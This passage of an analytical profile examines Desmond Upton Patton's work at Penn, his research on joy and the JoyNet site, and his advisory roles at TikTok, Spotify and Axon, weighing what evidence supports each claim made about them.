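Patton thought hiring more Black and Latino engineers would not be enough. He told Social Work Today that they "can produce the same set of biases," and that companies also needed people with different experiences and ways of thinking. In *To Make Good Policy on AI, Talk to Social Workers*, Mathiyazhagan, Kleiner and Patton (2021) urged lawmakers to pass a federal law on the safe use of AI that would give individuals ownership of their data. They wanted social workers to measure the harm a system did and check its data with community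 partners. They also asked for public money to teach technology in schools that served children of color.

One of their reasons is weak. They cited an estimate that social work has only a 3% risk of automation and concluded that its role in AI development is "imperative," but a job can be hard to automate and still be of no use in designing software. A better reason is that social workers already work with people whom these systems are likely to misjudge. But social workers in child protection also investigate families, and many of those families would not choose them as their representatives.

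SAFElab hired community members and set up advisory teams, but Patton admitted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why AI Needs Social Workers and “non-tech” Folks* (2019) that "we do struggle here" and that the lab did not always get it right. The lab's ethical guidelines, published by the Annenberg School for Communication, call for monthly meetings of a board that includes formerly gang-involved young people. An advisory board has much less power than the veto he wanted companies to accept.

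The lab's studies support a narrower claim, that people who know a community can label its posts better than outsiders can. They did not test whether a social worker in a company would prevent harm. A company could test this by giving the same product plans to two teams, only one of which included social workers and local residents, and recording the harms each team predicted. After launch, it could count the harms that occurred. It could also publish how often residents objected to a product and whether it changed or dropped the product as a result.

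The veto raises a harder problem because people within a community disagree. In a neighborhood with many shootings, a mother who has lost a son may want the police to read threats on Instagram, while her neighbor's son may have the most to fear from it. Patton's proposal would include both of them in the discussion, but it does not settle whose objection should count.

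## What has Patton done at Penn since 2022?

The University of Pennsylvania announced on June 7, 2022, that Patton would become its thirty-first Penn Integrates Knowledge (PIK) University Professor, and he started on July 1. Amy Gutmann, then Penn's president, launched the program in 2005 to recruit scholars whose work crosses disciplines, according to Penn Almanac's *Desmond Upton Patton*. Patton's two main appointments are in the School of Social Policy & Practice (SP2) and the Annenberg School for Communication. He also has a secondary appointment in psychiatry at the medical school and has since added one at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

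Sara Bachman, the dean of SP2, recruited Patton after they had emailed for several years. He told García that the job had "felt a little unattainable" but also like exactly the right one. SAFElab and four researchers moved with him. McKeown stayed at Columbia, and she and Patton were still publishing together in 2025.

Penn has made some large claims about Patton's influence. Penn Almanac reported that technology companies had "widely adopted" the algorithms he helped develop, but did not name any. When two podcast hosts asked Patton in 2025 how to use CASM, his procedure for recording a post's context, on a large scale, he answered "I don't know" and said that his team had not done it. Companies have certainly sought his advice, but that is not the same as adopting his algorithms. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Brian and Randi Schwartz University Professorship* also states that a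 Supreme Court brief in the *Elonis* case cited his 2018 study of grief and aggression, which is impossible because the Court decided the case in 2015.

### Titles and honors

Patton arrived as the Brian and Randi Schwartz University Professor. Brian Schwartz, an investment executive and vice chair of SP2's board of advisors, and his wife had paid for the chair that year. Patton still introduced himself by that title in *Through to Thriving*, an interview with Navaroli (2025) that came out on June 8. By December 18, he was the Waldo E. Johnson Jr. Professor, the title given in *Centering joy in AI development and implementation* (Moser, 2025).

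Patton remains a PIK professor, and the new name does not necessarily mean a new job. Full professors at Annenberg typically receive an endowed chair and can name it after a person they choose, according to Sloane in *New Chair to Honor Professor Emeritus Carolyn Marvin*.

He was also SP2's first chief strategy officer by 2023, with the rather vague task of aligning the school's values with a larger vision. Rosati (2024) still used that title for him in September 2024. *SP2's Dr. Desmond Patton named to AASWSW Class of 2026* (Easterly, 2025) listed him as chief innovation officer on December 11, 2025. Moser's article still used the old title a week later, so the change was probably recent.

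The National Academy of Medicine elected Patton in 2023, as one of 100 new members and one of five from Penn (listed in Penn Today's *National Academy of Medicine elects five new members from Penn*). On January 17, 2026, the American Academy of Social Work and Social Welfare inducted him and eight others. This academy is much less famous, but it represents social work, the profession in which he once couldn't find a mentor.

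### The Penn Center for Inclusive Innovation & Technology

Patton is the founding faculty director of a small center at SP2 that tries to involve Philadelphia residents in developing technology. Penn set it up in 2023, though the exact date is uncertain. According to Penn Center for Innovation's *SAFELab takes space at Pennovation Center*, SAFElab moved in April into the Pennovation Center, where Penn houses startups, and began developing the center there. On May 9, Penn advertised for an executive director (University of Pennsylvania, *Executive Director, Penn Center for Inclusive Innovation*, 2023), and it later hired Ken Miles.

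The center was first meant to help the startups in the building think about diversity, equity and inclusion while designing their products. It has since turned more toward the city. The University of Pennsylvania's *Inclusive Innovation*, an appeal to donors, describes a speaker series for practitioners and an artist in residence, Pierre-Christophe Gam, who makes augmented and virtual reality works about people's dreams. Much of the other work it describes was still being planned. The staff intended to tour neighborhoods and listen to residents. They also wanted to start a fellowship linking local communities with Penn faculty and students, but had no money for it.

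The most concrete project in the appeal is a youth council that SAFElab had already set up. It pays local teenagers to join design sessions. Miles's job now includes promoting responsible AI practices, according to Penn SP2's *Ken Miles*. He and Patton were listed on a panel about designing with communities during Philly Tech Week 2026. Patton has said he hopes the center will become "a conscious heartbeat for Penn," which would be hard to measure. If a startup changed a product because teenagers on the council disliked it, that would be better evidence that the center works.

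### Why did he start studying joy?

Patton was tired. In a 2024 lecture, he said, "I have been looking at pain and trauma for over a decade," and added that the work had come to a halt for him, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Can Technology Spark Joy and Imagination*. He also thought he had missed that young people in his data sometimes posted a joke, a meme or a song to calm things down when a friend was getting into a fight online. Around the same time he was reading André Brock, a scholar at Georgia Tech who had written about how Black users shared joy on Twitter.

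SAFElab's own labels would have made the jokes easy to miss, because a joke meant to end an argument would usually have been labeled "other."

He began with a course, "Journey to Joy," which García reported he would teach to graduate students in the fall of 2023, although he had never studied the subject. Students read some psychology, listen to podcasts and watch documentaries. For homework they might go to a comedy show or spend a day without a phone, then write about it in a journal. Each student also organizes a joyful event, such as a dinner party, for a community they belong to. They draw the personal life they would like on one side of a large card and the professional life they would like on the other, then look for what the two have in common. Patton told Navaroli that he assigns no 20-page papers and that most students get an A. Many say it is their best class, though he acknowledges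 that the people who sign up are already looking for joy.

The course led to JoyNet, a website where young people can look for joyful posts and meet others who want the same. Microsoft funded it with a gift. Patton's team asked councils of young people in New York and Philadelphia to define joy in words and pictures. Council members complained that social media kept recommending things based on interests they no longer had. Computer scientists at Columbia then trained software to find TikTok posts that matched the young people's ideas of joy, and the team hoped to add Instagram.

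By June 2025 the team had finished building JoyNet and planned to try it with young people in Philadelphia that summer "to see if anybody will actually use this platform," Patton said in *And We Feel Fine with Beth Rudden and Katie Smith*. If that went well, he wanted to run a clinical study in three cities with people who had conditions such as anxiety or depression. Six months later, Moser reported that the researchers still planned to test their ideas about joy on JoyNet.

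In the announcement for U-M Ross Business + Impact's talk *From Principles to Product*, Patton describes joy as "an intervention we can design for." If so, it needs to be tested like other mental health interventions. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of teenagers to use JoyNet, leave the rest with their usual apps, and compare their moods some weeks later. The result is hard to predict, because a lonely teenager who sees other people enjoying themselves may well feel worse.

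### Can developers build joy into AI?

Patton and seven co-authors, including McKeown, proposed that developers consider joy when they choose a team and when they plan, design, update and release a model. Patton presented the work at a conference at the Sorbonne in 2025, and it appeared in *The Paris Journal on AI & Digital Ethics*. He and his co-authors object that technology companies try to increase engagement without caring whether people stay because they are happy or furious. They want teams to include sociologists, anthropologists and linguists as well as engineers. The paper also has four questions for developers to discuss, such as "How can joy shape assumptions, goals, and team reflexivity?"

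The idea came partly from a study that was designed to examine grief and distress. The researchers recruited university students in New York and Black residents of Harlem to use a social media site built for research, and prompted them to write about their emotions and their causes. Between February and December 2022, 125 people wrote 949 posts. According to Moser, the most striking theme was joy. People wrote about hope, gratitude, love and faith as ways of coping.

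This was a more considerate way of collecting data than the lab's early work, in which researchers took tweets from young people who had not agreed to take part. Patton has come to see that as a danger. All Tech Is Human's *Mitigating AI Harms on Marginalized Populations*, a summary of a December 2024 conversation with him, warns that taking people's data without proper consent can cause significant harm. But people who volunteer for a study and are asked about their feelings may write more thoughtfully than they would on TikTok. The finding that grieving people value joy also does not show that software can recognize joy, or that seeing more of it would help them.

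A more basic difficulty with the proposal is that joy is hard to measure. Companies optimize for engagement largely because they can count it. Patton defines joy in the paper as both an emotion and "a tool for liberation, freedom-building, and reimagining possibility," and he told Navaroli that joy is personal and that textbooks offer "a million different definitions." An engineer who wanted to increase joy would need to count something in its place. Laughing emojis would be easy to count, but people also use them to mock each other.

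Patton's best example concerns the moderation of violent videos. In August 2023, a group of white boaters attacked a Black riverboat worker at a dock in Montgomery, Alabama, and Black bystanders defended him. When companies that Patton advised discussed what to do with videos of the fight, he told them that for many Black viewers it had been "a liberating, joyful moment." A moderator who knew only that the videos contained violence would have missed this, but one who understood it would still have had to decide whether to leave them up. The example is a good argument for consulting people like Patton, but a weaker one for optimizing a system for joy, since the same video would score high on both joy and harm.

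So far, Patton and his colleagues have published the proposal and built JoyNet, but the claim that joy-centered design makes AI better for anyone is untested. Money may be an obstacle, since by June 2025 Patton had lost two grants from the National Science Foundation, which had also supported the joy paper. He told Navaroli that the government took them "because we care about Black folks" and queer people, not because the research was failing. He did not identify the grants.

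### Should he advise Axon?

Patton joined Twitter's academic research advisory board in 2020 and has since left the platform. He now sits on Spotify's Safety Advisory Council, TikTok's U.S. Content Advisory Council and the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. Penn SP2's *Desmond Upton Patton* lists all three memberships.

These are advisory jobs, and the companies make the decisions. Patton told Rudden and Smith that TikTok asks its council how to bring more context into decisions about posts, and that Spotify's members discuss what safety means for podcasts. Axon's council gives its views on a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to the company's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. Patton says the meetings are more than talk because the councils usually report to a senior executive who has "a budget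 and power to actualize these things."

Axon is the most controversial of the three, particularly for someone who had accused the police of conducting stop and frisk online. Patton was still at Columbia when Axon named him as a facilitator of its Community Advisory Coalition, which discussed products with the company's staff.

Axon had a separate ethics board, which had persuaded it to keep facial recognition off its body cameras. In June 2022, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan for drones armed with Tasers. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, said he "begged" Smith not to go public before consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Within a week, nine of the 12 members had resigned, as The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) recounts. By the time that article appeared, Axon had bought a company that made military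 drones.

Axon announced the new council, with Patton as its facilitator, on September 1, 2022, less than three months after the resignations. In the company's press release, carried by TMCnet (2022), he said Axon was showing its commitment to "addressing race in technology" and called the council "a step in the right direction."

Axon may benefit more from its council of academics and community leaders than the public does. It can cite the council when it sells equipment to the police and ignore the members when they object, which is roughly how it had just treated its previous advisers. Patton's own proposal for technology companies would have let the people affected by a system veto it, but Axon's council has nothing like that power.

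Still, the first board did get facial recognition off the cameras, which nine professors writing op-eds probably could not have done. If everyone who distrusts the police refused to advise Axon, the company would hear mostly from its customers. Patton said in June 2025, a week after meeting the council in Seattle to discuss new products, that companies such as these were still putting money into this work while diversity programs were under attack, and "that should be applauded." He mentioned no product that Axon had changed or dropped on the council's advice.

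One such product would help his case more than access to executives. The first board's experience suggests that advisers can influence the company before it has made up its mind, unless the chief executive wants something badly enough. Patton's council sees products early, which is the right time, but it sees only some of them and might not see the next armed drone. Axon could settle much of the argument by publishing what the council objected to and what the company did next.

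### What has he said about AI since 2025?

Patton mostly argues that technology companies build too fast and with too few of the right people. He told Rudden and Smith that these companies understand the value of "thick data," meaning a small number of posts with a detailed explanation of each, but that "it doesn't make money." Companies face pressure from investors and competitors, and tend to consult communities only after something has gone wrong. He usually advises them to do research with those communities from the start. He thought better data might eventually bring in more users, but said companies would first need strong examples of this.

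He based much of this on his early attempts to process African American English, around 2015 and 2016. "Every single time it would fail," he said, a stronger claim than his team's published results support. Companies may still need people from the community to interpret posts, but a test on current language models would be more persuasive than those early attempts.

Patton was blunter about surveillance, saying that law enforcement was collecting people's posts as evidence without rigorously checking whether it had understood them. He compared this with the way immigration authorities were detaining people over what they had said. He also acknowledged that methods like his could be misused to watch Black and Latino communities more closely. Given that concern, it is odd that Penn, on its page about the Schwartz chair, recommends CASM to businesses that want to monitor workplace messages for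 "potentially incendiary language," though the suggestion is Penn's and not a quotation from Patton.

He preferred a medical use. A therapist who doesn't recognize how a patient expresses grief may offer the wrong treatment, and he thought better interpretation of posts could help. He also complained that platforms were pushing people to opposite sides over the war between Israel and the Palestinians, and wished they would use their power to find common ground.

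His 2026 statements are more general. When the social work academy inducted him, he said its recognition reflected a commitment to keeping public interest technology "accountable to the realities of everyday life," according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Desmond Upton Patton Named 2026 Fellow of the American Academy*. He added that the future of social work would depend partly on "what we build and who we build it with."

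### The book about Gakirah Barnes

When Penn hired Patton in 2022, it listed a forthcoming book from the University of California Press, *Facing Gakirah: Lessons on Violence, Loss and Humanity from the Digital Streets of Chicago*. He was still writing it three years later, when Navaroli interviewed him.

Patton had published several papers about Barnes without speaking to her family. For the book, he had to call her mother, and he told García he was terrified that she hated him and would hate the work. They talked over several Zoom sessions during the pandemic. He said that she did not hate him and that she thought the work was important. The conversations give him an account of Barnes from someone who had known her all her life, which the 408 messages in his first study could not provide.
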